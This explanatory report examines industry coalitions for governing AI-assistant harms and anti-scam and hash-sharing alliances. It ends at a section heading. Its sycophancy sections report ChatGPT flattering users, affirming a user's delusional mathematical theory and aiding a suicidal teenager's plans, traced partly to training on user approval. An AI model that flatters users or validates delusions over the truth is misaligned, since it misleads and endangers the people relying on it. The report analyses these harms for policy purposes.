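# Industry coalitions as a way to govern consumer harms from AI assistants

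## Consumer harms from AI assistants and the kinds of industry pact

An industry coalition, or pact, is an agreement among companies, often from several sectors, to act together against a harm. For example, banks, telephone companies and web platforms exchange data on scammers, social networks pool digital fingerprints of illegal images, and card networks require shops to follow security rules. An AI assistant is a general chatbot or companion app, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Replika, that talks with the public and increasingly acts on people's behalf. Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to Pew surveys cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Some of these users have come to harm. Whether a pact among the makers of AI assistants could reduce such harm depends on who causes it and on what a company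 gives up by preventing it.

### Sycophancy and related harms

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. An assistant is sycophantic if it praises a hopeless business plan or drops a correct answer because the user objects. Warmth alone is not sycophancy. In a letter to AI companies, US state attorneys general (2025) defined sycophancy more broadly, as when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They included flattery as well as replies that fuel anger or urge impulsive actions.

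Part of the cause is a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, they can rate agreeable replies above accurate ones. Researchers have measured this effect in experiments.

Sycophancy overlaps with several other harms, most closely the encouragement of delusion or self-harm. In a complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General (2026) described Allan Brooks, a man without a high-school diploma who came to believe over weeks of conversation that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. When he asked whether ChatGPT was only role-playing, it replied that the theory was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed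 with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The complaint also covers the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and received help with his plans.

Emotional dependence develops more slowly and is harder to see. Florida's lawyers cited a four-week study from the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the correlation does not show which came first.

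An assistant can give bad medical or financial advice without flattering the user. In one study cited in the same complaint, two users described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to an assistant. It correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A company could eliminate sycophancy without fixing ordinary errors like this one. Helping scammers is a different kind of harm, because the user is the wrongdoer and the victim may never have used the assistant.

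Nobody knows how common the worst outcomes are. JCOTS found little scientific evidence that design features such as sycophancy cause emotional harm at the population level, but a growing body of evidence that the two are correlated. It also concluded that separating "AI companions" from general chatbots makes little sense for policy, because both use the same technology and people use both for company. A pact that covered only companion apps would therefore miss much of the problem.

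### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's own accounts describe the best-documented failure of this kind. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation that OpenAI published that week.

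OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, whose feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations increased sycophancy, although the company had no evidence that it does so in general.

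None of the checks before launch stopped the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some in-house testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their main worry was tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

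OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Both the diagnosis and the remedy rest on the company's word, and it called the diagnosis an early assessment. The episode does show that a company can correct itself, since OpenAI noticed the fault and reversed it within days. But users had complained in public, which made the fault easy to notice. A milder update that raised approval scores without drawing complaints could have passed the same checks and stayed in place.

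### The attorneys general's letter and the lawsuits

A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under its consumer-protection laws. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about children's safety, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). On 9 December, a second letter explicitly addressed sycophancy. Its 42 signatories were the attorneys general of 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*. California and Texas did not sign. Eight of the letter's 13 addressees were makers of general assistants or large technology companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI). The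 other five names came from the companion-app business (Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Nomi AI and Chai AI).

The state attorneys general objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including one that presents the software as a living person. Read literally, this definition covers every factual mistake. A pact that copied it would immediately put all its members in breach, so a pact would need a narrower definition.

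The attorneys general made 16 demands, which cover company practices as well as the wording of replies. They said companies should test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, commit to publishing the results, and let outside researchers examine models and publish findings without the company's approval. Companies should also separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, make named executives responsible, and submit to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review. They should display a permanent warning on the screen where users type. After release, they should publicly log incidents, notify users who have received harmful outputs, and recall a product if they cannot control the problem. The attorneys general asked companies to commit to these measures by 16 January 2026.

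Several of these demands match, almost word for word, proposals that Georgetown Law (2025) had published five weeks earlier. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, former officials of two federal consumer agencies, wrote those proposals. They thought firms were unlikely to adopt the measures on their own, because the measures may conflict with how the firms make money.

The signatories backed the letter's request with an implicit threat by citing duties that state law already imposes: to warn of risks, to keep defective products off the market, to avoid unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. Florida acted on this on 1 June 2026, when its Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. The complaint describes sycophancy as a deliberate design that keeps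 people talking, produces training data and sells subscriptions. Its evidence includes a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little by itself, since the correct answer to many questions is yes. If OpenAI's account of April 2025 is right, at least one episode of sycophancy was accidental, so Florida would need other evidence of intent.

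On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Five of the eight, like Florida, had signed the December letter. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. California's attorney general sued in November over deceptive safety claims and dangerous models, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Private plaintiffs had sued earlier, and in February OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had joined a number of mental-health cases into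 one California proceeding. All of these suits rest on allegations, and some may concern versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since changed.

OpenAI responded to a lawsuit by eight states by pointing to its parental controls and other safeguards. It also said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Two months earlier, Meta had agreed to new child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement over social media and quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A company that has to adopt safeguards would like its rivals to adopt them too, so lawsuits can lead companies to support industry-wide rules even when appeals to conscience did not.

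### Self-regulation, co-regulation and law

Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, and no regulator can enforce them. Under co-regulation, the industry drafts the rules, and a public regulator approves them and can enforce them. Law, meaning a statute or an official regulation, binds every company in its scope, including those that opposed it. A regulatory backstop is a public authority that can act when a pact's members break its rules or when outsiders refuse to join. Co-regulation includes a backstop, and general consumer law can sometimes provide one for self-regulation.

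Companies have mostly set their own rules for AI assistants, although 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of July 2026. The companies do not share a vocabulary. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found no internationally accepted definition of responsible behaviour. None of the four companies named a person on its website who is accountable for such behaviour.

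JCOTS judged that social media companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective. That judgment concerns promises with little to enforce them, and consumer law can help enforce a promise. The states suing OpenAI argue that a company deceives the public when it advertises safety that it does not deliver. By that reasoning, a company that publicly joined a pact on sycophancy and then ignored it would give prosecutors grounds for a case. That risk would also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

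A pact can share data, set standards and discipline its members. The shared data may be signals, which point to abuse (a scam web address or phone number, for example), or hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that let companies match a file without sending it. A standard might be a test that every product must pass before release. Discipline can mean fines, public naming, expulsion or a liability shift, which is a rule that moves the cost of a loss to the party that failed to take a set precaution. Many pacts do only one or two of these three things, and members have the most reason to leave out discipline.

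A pact's most important job depends on where the harm comes from. When a scammer targets customers of several companies, the companies and their customers have a common enemy. A bank that shares a fraudulent phone number gives up little and may later get a useful one in return. With sycophancy, the member's own product causes the harm, and the member may profit from it for as long as users enjoy the flattery. The data also differ, since a log of an assistant's sycophantic replies can be used as evidence in a lawsuit against its maker. Some harms involve both an outsider and a member's product. If a fraudster uses an assistant to write convincing messages, companies could warn each other about the account, but the maker still decides how readily its assistant complies.

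### The free-rider problem

A free rider is a company that benefits from a pact without making the sacrifices it requires. A hypothetical example shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Three firms run rival assistants. Each can cut sycophancy, but loses engagement worth 2 by doing so. Each firm's cut also gives all three firms a gain in public trust worth 1 apiece, because people who hear of fewer bad incidents think better of all assistants.

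If all three firms comply, each gains 3 in trust and loses 2 by making the cut, for a net gain of 1. If one firm defects, it gains 2 in trust from the other two firms' cuts and loses nothing, for a net gain of 2. The two firms that complied each gain 2 and lose 2, for a net gain of 0.

| Number of the other two firms that comply | Result for a firm that complies | Result for a firm that defects |
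|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

A firm that makes a cut gives up 2 and creates 3 units of trust, so the cut benefits the industry as a whole. But that firm receives only 1 of the 3 units, so it does better by 1 if it defects, whatever the others do. Left to themselves, all three firms defect and end with 0, although each would get 1 if everyone complied.

A penalty above 1 makes complying the better choice. For example, a penalty of 1.5 leaves a lone defector with 0.5 instead of 2, less than the 1 it would earn by complying. If inspections catch only half of all defectors, the penalty must exceed 2 to have the same effect. It must also apply to firms that never signed, because if one of the three stays outside, the two members end up with 0 each, the same as with no pact.

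The example assumes that cutting sycophancy is expensive, but the evidence is mixed. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the flattering model, which suggests a short-run cost. After withdrawing the model, however, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If users tire of flattery over months, the true cost is lower, and a firm in the example would cut sycophancy without a pact at any cost below 1. Competition discourages such patience. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), William Tong, who signed the December letter for Connecticut, said the companies were in an "arms race" to deploy more powerful and profitable technology.

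### Five questions to ask of a pact

The same five questions apply to a scam-data exchange and to a code for chatbots:

1. Who must join? A pact works badly if the companies that cause the most harm can stay out and take the customers whom stricter rivals annoy. The December letter went to small companion-app makers such as Nomi AI and Chai AI as well as to Google and Microsoft, which gives some idea of how wide a pact on sycophancy would have to be.
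2. What do the members exchange? It may be signals, hashes, test results or nothing more than good intentions.
3. What does a defector lose? Expulsion from a card network can cost a shop its ability to take card payments. Removal from a list of signatories may cost a company an afternoon of bad publicity.
4. Who checks? OpenAI promised to test its own models for sycophancy, whereas the attorneys general wanted outside audits that regulators could review. A member that grades itself can change the test.
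5. Did the harm fall? Pacts like to publish counts of members, meetings and items exchanged, all of which can rise while the harm rises too. An honest answer needs a measure that stays the same over time. For AI assistants that is already a difficulty: when OpenAI published figures in 2025 on users who showed signs of mental distress, it warned, as Georgetown Law pointed out, that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

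## Anti-scam alliances: the Global Signal Exchange and the 2026 industry accord

A scam often passes through several companies' services before the victim loses money. The scammer may register a domain name for a fake shop, advertise it on a social network, text the victim from a disguised phone number and collect the payment through a bank. Each company sees only what happens on its own service, and may not know that another company has already caught the same scammer. Companies form anti-scam alliances to share this information.

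The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit based in the Netherlands, brings together governments, police forces, banks and technology companies. In October 2024 GASA, Google and the DNS Research Federation announced a data-sharing service called the Global Signal Exchange. The DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, already ran a platform for sharing abuse reports, and Google supplied money, AI tools and data. The partners' stated goal was to halve online fraud within a decade.

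### The path of one scam address

Suppose Google finds a fake shoe shop among the merchants on its shopping service. It can remove the shop from its listings, but the website stays online and the scammer can advertise it elsewhere. Google therefore submits the web address to the exchange. Its first contribution in 2024 consisted of more than 100,000 web addresses belonging to bad merchants.

Another member of the exchange might have found the shop first. Microsoft, Meta and Spamhaus, which tracks abusive internet addresses, also supply data. Singapore's government technology agency joined in September 2025 to exchange signals on scam websites, according to GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025).

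Only accredited organisations can use the exchange. Applicants need either a good reason to fight online scams or the means to act against them, according to Identity Week's *Microsoft and Meta join the Global Signal Exchange*. That test is broad enough to admit a bank, a telephone company or a seller of domain names. The organisers still vet applicants, which is sensible because a scammer with access could see which of his sites the members had caught. An accepted member signs one agreement with the exchange instead of a separate contract with each partner, according to *Let's Stop Chasing Ghosts* (2026) by Kaganovich, Naumann and two colleagues, all of whom work at Google. They counted more than 100 accredited organisations in February 2026.

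Google next chooses whether to share the address with one member, a selected group or everyone. Members can also share data anonymously, according to Oxford Information Labs' *About the Global Signal Exchange*. A police force might want such limits while it investigates the people behind a site. Data-protection law also restricts some sharing, particularly when a signal identifies a person.

The response depends on the recipient. Singapore's police have a system that reviews hundreds of thousands of websites a day and helps officers decide which to disrupt. A domain seller could suspend the shop's domain name, and a bank could stop payments to the shop. Google uses incoming signals to take down accounts, train its detection software and refer cases to the police. In one pilot with a law-enforcement agency, Google's staff started with a few dozen suspicious accounts and found a large cluster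 that pointed to a group or individual in West Africa.

The exchange encourages members that collect abuse data to share it, and lets members decide how to use the data they receive. A bank could therefore block payments to the fake shop within the hour while a social network kept showing its advertisements. A member could also take data without contributing any. Such free riding does limited damage, because one member's use of a signal doesn't make it less useful to the others.

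The exchange puts some public pressure on companies by publishing league tables that rank those in the internet's core infrastructure by the number of abuse reports they attract. A company that hosts many fake shops might act to improve its position. But a large company will attract more reports than a small one with the same standards, so a fair ranking has to adjust for size. As Kaganovich and colleagues describe them, the tables would also leave out social networks that carry the fake shops' advertisements.

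Mistakes can spread through the same channels. If Google has misjudged an honest shop, several recipients may block it at once. When Microsoft and Meta joined in 2025, the organisers said the system would include a feedback loop to reward fast reporting, action against threats and quality control. The loop could help an honest shop if recipients used it to report corrections.

### What a billion signals measure

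The exchange opened in January 2025 with 40 million web addresses and domain names. It held 212 million signals by mid-May, according to Google's *Leveraging AI through the Global Signal Exchange to tackle scams* (2025). The total exceeded 380 million by September and 1 billion by February 2026. These figures, which the founders and members supplied, are good evidence that organisations, including direct competitors, will share data about scammers, but they are little help in estimating how much money the exchange has saved.

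Part of the growth came from counting more kinds of data. The exchange started with web addresses and domains, then added IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet), phone numbers and email accounts, so one fake shop can produce several signals. Other signals are predictions. WhoisXML API, a domain-data company, contributes a daily list of newly registered domains that are "likely" to serve phishing or other scams, according to GASA's *WhoisXML API Joins Global Signal Exchange*. Lucien Taylor, a co-founder of the exchange, said that a feature built on Google's Gemini model can also "generate a vast amount of new signals".

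A signal prevents a loss only if somebody uses it in time. By May 2025, Google had contributed 7 million signals to the Global Signal Exchange and taken in 16 million, about 8% of the exchange's total. It had connected several products by then, some only partly. Still, if a founder with Google's resources had taken in so little, many of the signals may have had few users.

A made-up example shows how much the number of signals shared can differ from the losses prevented. Members share 1,000 scam addresses, of which 600 still work when the recipients get them. The recipients had already found 400 of these themselves. They block half of the remaining 200 before another victim pays. Each of these 100 sites would have taken a further $500, but the scammers recover half of that by opening new sites. The exchange has therefore prevented losses of 100 × $500 × ½, or $25,000. If members then submit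 another 1,000 addresses of sites that have already closed, the number of signals doubles but the prevented loss stays at $25,000.

Smaller trials come closer to showing an effect. GASA's *Global Signal Exchange* (2025) reports that at a GASA summit in March 2025, André Naumann of Google described a pilot in which Google and Meta exchanged scam signals and quickly acted against the accounts involved. That suggests the data were accurate enough to use, but it doesn't show how many people were protected from scams or whether the companies would have found the accounts a few days later anyway.

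### The Vienna accord

On 16 March 2026, at the United Nations Global Fraud Summit in Vienna, 11 companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026). *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists the signatories as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. Romance scammers look for victims on dating apps such as Tinder, which Match Group owns, and fraudsters often imitate well-known retailers. No bank or telephone company signed. Among makers of AI assistants, Anthropic and xAI did not sign, nor did the companion-app companies that received the attorneys general's letter in December 2025.

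Companies had previously exchanged information during particular investigations. Nathaniel Gleicher, who leads Meta's anti-fraud work, said the accord would allow regular exchanges, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026). The accord groups the companies' commitments under four goals.

| Goal | Main commitments | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Detect scams, ban them in terms of use and enforce the ban "in a timely manner"; promote identity checks in proportion to the risk | How quickly to enforce the ban, and whose identity to check |
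| Cooperation | Share information on scam trends through bodies such as GASA and the Global Signal Exchange; give police a way to report scams | How much to share, and how often |
| Resilience | Keep systems secure; respond swiftly to new kinds of scam; protect privacy and free speech | How swiftly to respond |
| Public awareness | Teach people to recognise scams; give users a clear way to report them | What to do with a report, and by when |

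Every commitment in the accord is voluntary, and signatories carry it out "in line with their own policies and practices". The accord sets no deadlines, numerical targets or penalties, and it assigns nobody to check compliance. If a platform took three weeks to remove a fake investment advertisement that a user had reported, it could still describe its enforcement as timely, and no other signatory could prove otherwise from the text. Privacy Guides' *Big Tech Creates “Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud”* (2026) called the accord "a bit light on the technical details". The vagueness also makes it harder for a regulator to treat a broken commitment as a deceptive promise to consumers.

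The companies were more specific about what they wanted from governments. They asked governments to declare scam prevention a national priority, give police dedicated budgets and tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and impose criminal sanctions on groups involved in scams. They also wanted clearer laws on sharing data and "Good Samaritan" protection, which would shield companies from undue liability or regulatory penalties when they act against scams in good faith. Without it, a platform that wrongly blocked an honest shop might be sued. How much this protection benefited consumers would depend on its wording, because a loosely worded law could also shield companies that made little effort to stop scams.

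The accord does not require signatories to publish progress reports, so outsiders can judge each company only by what it chooses to disclose. On the day of signing, Karen Courington, a vice-president at Google, said that in 2026 the company would share more information through the Global Signal Exchange, hold summits with international partners and release guides on data sharing, public policy and referrals to the police. Outsiders can check whether Google does these things, but it could do all of them in a year when scams increased.

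### Joint operations with the police

Two months after the Vienna summit, several signatories joined a far more concrete project. For a week from 18 May 2026, the Scam Center Strike Force, a US Justice Department unit, brought technology companies together in Washington with the FBI, the Secret Service and police from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Thailand. They targeted criminal networks in Southeast Asia that run romance and investment scams, often from guarded compounds where some workers are victims of forced labour.

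The companies held different evidence. Meta could see the accounts that approached victims, while Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, could trace payments. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, could cut off equipment that the compounds used to get online. Security Boulevard's *Meta, Microsoft, DOJ, and Others Disrupt Southeast Asia Scam Compounds* (2026) reports that the government also gave information to the companies, which included Apple and Google.

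Meta removed 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups from Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, and Thai police arrested 63 people, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026). Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency, according to WebWire's fuller text of the announcement, *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces*. Starlink has disconnected thousands of terminals, but the announcement presents this as part of a continuing effort, so only some of the disconnections may have resulted from the week in Washington.

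Meta and the Thai police had worked together on two earlier, much smaller operations. ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026) gives the results of both.

| Operation | Removed by Meta | Police action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 59,000 accounts, pages and groups | 6 arrest warrants |
| March 2026 | More than 150,000 accounts | 21 arrests |
| May–June 2026 | 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups | 63 arrests |

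Removals grew more than twentyfold in half a year. Better cooperation may explain some of that growth, but so may a wider search or more fake accounts. Scammers can also replace a removed account more easily than an arrested manager. The $3 million was small compared with worldwide losses. If those losses are $442 billion a year, the estimate the accord's signatories used, victims lose another $3 million in less than four minutes.

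The operation cannot count as a result of the accord, because a government unit convened it and earlier operations had begun before the companies signed. It does show what public authorities add to a pact, since companies can close accounts and freeze assets on their own services, but only police can arrest the people who run the scams.

### Japan's alliance and the role of AI companies

A permanent organisation, the Japan Trust and Safety Association (JTSA), is behind Japan's new alliance. On 1 June, the association said it was preparing a Japan Anti-Scam Alliance with Google Japan and the security company Trend Micro as founding partners (JTSA, 2026). It announced on 26 August that the alliance had been formed, with Meta, OpenAI Japan and TikTok Japan among the participants, according to ケータイ Watch's *GoogleやOpenAI参画の「JASA」設立、8月より詐欺情報共有へ* (2026). The report's headline gives August as the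 start of information sharing.

The alliance is meant to be a neutral, non-profit hub where platforms, telephone companies, banks, security firms and government agencies compare what they know, according to Morning Sun's *Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok join Japan’s new push*. It plans to follow each scam from the first contact to the final payment. Banks and telephone companies are central to that plan, but the Vienna accord includes neither. Three months after the launch, it is too early to expect a measurable effect on losses.

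OpenAI has joined three of these groups in under a year. It became a Foundation Member of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in December 2025 (GASA, *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member*, 2025), signed the Vienna accord in March 2026, and had joined the Japanese alliance by August. An AI company can offer such groups at least three things.

The most visible is Scam.org, a free website for potential victims. It uses OpenAI's models to answer questions about suspicious messages, websites and calls in more than 50 languages, according to GASA's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Launches Scam.org with OpenAI and Key Partners* (2026). GASA also planned to feed users' reports into the Global Signal Exchange, which Scam.org has since joined. A scam checker must resist sycophancy to be useful. Someone who has fallen in love with a romance scammer may badly want to hear that the relationship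 is real, and an assistant that agrees could cost them their savings.

AI companies can also help investigators analyse data. Google's Gemini, for example, searches the exchange for signs that scammers are imitating a particular brand.

The third contribution would be data about customers who misuse the AI company's own product. Scammers use generative AI to write persuasive messages, imitate voices and build fake investment sites. The maker of an assistant may therefore see a scam while the criminal is still drafting it, before any bank or social network could. It could warn other companies about the phone numbers, web addresses and payment details in the drafts. Of the three contributions, this one would rely most directly on information that only an AI company has, and it would also reveal how often scammers find the company's assistant useful. The Vienna accord requires OpenAI to ban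 scams in its terms of use and enforce the ban, but it does not specify how reliably ChatGPT must refuse to help a scammer.

### Members that earn money from scam advertising

The case for copying anti-scam alliances assumes that members and their users share an enemy, which is only partly true of a company that sells advertising. A scammer who buys an advertisement is an outsider attacking the platform's users, but he is also the platform's customer. Engadget's *Meta took down over a million scam accounts in joint operation* covers the June operation and also mentions reports that Meta makes billions of dollars a year from scam advertising. If those reports are right, Meta has been helping police catch some scammers while selling advertising to others.

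Joining an alliance does little to remove this conflict of interest. A platform can share a scammer's web address with the exchange and still keep the scammer's advertising money. The Vienna accord does not mention advertising. Its signatories promise to promote identity checks in general, but not to verify every advertiser, refund victims or give up revenue from advertisements that prove fraudulent.

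Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta has commercial reasons for this large effort, since users who lose money may trust the platform less and honest advertisers may leave. But nearly 13 million of the scam advertisements stayed up until somebody reported them. The total also excludes advertisements that Meta never detected, and it does not show how many people saw the others before they were removed or what the advertisers had paid.

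Meta already publishes a more useful kind of figure for some other harms. It estimates from samples that violent and graphic content makes up about 0.15% to 0.16% of what people view on Facebook. A similar rate for scam advertisements, measured the same way each year, would show whether users were seeing fewer of them. Meta said it was only beginning to share data on scams and would publish more.

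Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews disputes between users and social media platforms, has found many errors in how platforms handle individual complaints. It disagreed with platforms 80% of the time when they had left up potential scam content, according to GASA's *Appeals Centre Europe Report Points to Gaps in Social Media Scam Moderation*. In a transparency report covering October 2025 to September 2026, the centre reported that 86% of the scam content it reviewed broke the platforms' own rules. People usually appeal when they believe a platform has made a mistake, so neither figure gives the error rate for all reports, but both show that a platform can leave a scam online after a clear warning.

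Some consumer advocates think platforms should pay when they fail to stop scams. United to Stop Online Scams, an American coalition, urged Congress to hold technology companies accountable when their products and services facilitate fraud, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Sends Letter to Congress to Stop Growing Threat of Tech-Enabled Scams*. This would in effect shift liability from victims to companies. The coalition put Americans' losses to online scams at $148 billion a year.

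A calculation shows why liability could succeed where an alliance does not. Suppose an advertisement earns a platform $100 and, if it is a scam, costs victims $5,000. Without liability, the platform loses $100 by rejecting the advertisement and risks only some damage to its reputation by accepting it. If the platform has to repay the victims, accepting an advertisement with a 10% chance of being a scam brings in $100 but costs an average of $500, so rejecting it is more profitable. In this example, the same is true of any advertisement with more than a 2% chance of being a scam.

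That low threshold is also the main weakness of full liability. A platform that rejected every advertisement with a 3% chance of being a scam would turn away 97 honest advertisers for every 3 scammers. Small and new businesses would probably suffer most, because a platform knows little about them. A narrower rule would make the platform pay only if it had skipped a specified precaution, such as checking an advertiser's identity or acting on a report within a day. Britain and Australia have moved from voluntary scam codes towards binding duties.

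A narrow liability rule could coexist with the Good Samaritan protection the accord's signatories want. A law could protect a platform that blocks an honest advertiser by mistake and still hold it liable for ignoring reports of a fraudulent one. In the accord, the signatories ask governments only for the protection, but a legislature could require the precautions in return.

### Whether losses have fallen

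The available estimates do not show that scam losses have fallen since the exchange opened. When GASA launched Scam.org in March 2026, its general manager, Jorij Abraham, said that scams were "getting worse, not better" and that every report the alliance published showed rising numbers. GASA helped to found the exchange, so he had good reason to report any success he saw.

In the United States, losses from cyber fraud reported to the FBI rose by nearly 10% in 2024, to $13.7 billion. Fraud losses that consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, rose by 25%, to more than $12.5 billion. Both increases came before the exchange opened in January 2025, so they provide a baseline for judging it. Because losses were already growing quickly, the total could still rise even if an alliance prevented a good deal of fraud.

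Estimates of global losses vary too much to settle the matter. GASA put annual losses at more than $1 trillion in its 2024 report and at $442 billion in its 2025 report. The difference more likely reflects a change in how the researchers made the estimates than a real fall in losses. A real fall of more than half would mean that the world had passed the exchange's ten-year goal almost at once, which Abraham's remarks rule out. Estimates for the United States vary even more widely. The Federal Trade Commission has put the country's true annual losses at around $196 billion, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, nearly 16 times what consumers reported to it for 2024.

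Much of that gap exists because most victims never contact the authorities. In a GASA survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, 9% had lost money to a scam in the previous year but only 3% had reported a scam to the authorities, so at least two-thirds of those who lost money made no report. Successful awareness campaigns could increase officially reported losses because more victims would come forward.

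Surveys that ask the same question every year avoid some of these problems, but they cannot separate the effect of an alliance from that of better bank security or more arrests. Because organisations joined the exchange at different times, researchers could learn more by comparing customers' losses at a bank before and after it joined with losses over the same period at similar banks outside the exchange. They would need the banks' fraud records, and the Vienna accord does not commit its signatories to provide data for such a study.

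## Shared fingerprints of terrorist and child-abuse material

Companies exchange hashes, or digital fingerprints, of massacre videos and child-abuse photographs instead of sending the files to each other as they can with scam addresses. Each copy of a file sent would spread the harm, and possessing child-abuse images is a crime. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies founded and largely fund, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist material. Companies combat child abuse using hash lists from specialist organisations and a newer programme called Lantern, which also covers web addresses and accounts.

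### How a perceptual hash finds a copy

GIFCT accepts two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, finds only exact copies. If somebody alters one pixel, the hash changes completely, so saving an image at a lower quality is enough to escape detection. A perceptual hash, such as PDQ for images, changes only slightly when the image does, so it can find slightly altered copies. Perceptual hashes usually take more computing power to produce, store and compare, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, so the two kinds work best together.

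A simple perceptual hash involves four steps:

1. Software shrinks the image to a small grid of grey squares, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the image's average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a string of bits.
3. It compares this string with a stored one and counts the positions where the two differ.
4. It reports a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

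Suppose a database holds 10110010, the hash of a still from an attacker's video, and users of a platform upload four pictures.

| Uploaded picture | Hash | Bits that differ from 10110010 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved at lower quality | 10110011 | 1 |
| News photograph of a street | 11110000 | 2 |
| Copy with cropped edges and a caption | 10010111 | 3 |
| Holiday photograph | 01000110 | 5 |

A threshold of 1 catches the low-quality copy but misses the cropped one. A threshold of 3 catches both copies but also flags the news photograph. A threshold of 2 is the worst choice here because it makes both mistakes. No threshold sorts all four pictures correctly, so the platform has to choose between missing the cropped copy and flagging the news photograph.

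Longer hashes make the choice easier. With 8-bit hashes, 93 of the 256 possible strings lie within 3 bits of any stored hash (1 + 8 + 28 + 56), so an unrelated picture with a random hash would match 36% of the time. PDQ uses 256 bits, and two random strings of that length differ in about 128 places, so a chance match within 30 bits is almost impossible. The remaining false matches come mostly from pictures that do look alike, such as a propaganda still and a news report that reproduces it, because a hash records how a picture looks but not why somebody posted it.

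Even a low error rate can also produce many false matches on a large platform. If a platform received a billion images a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would flag 1,000 innocent posts every day. Moderators can check these if the platform has enough of them, but a platform without moderators has to delete the posts automatically or ignore the matches.

### GIFCT after Christchurch

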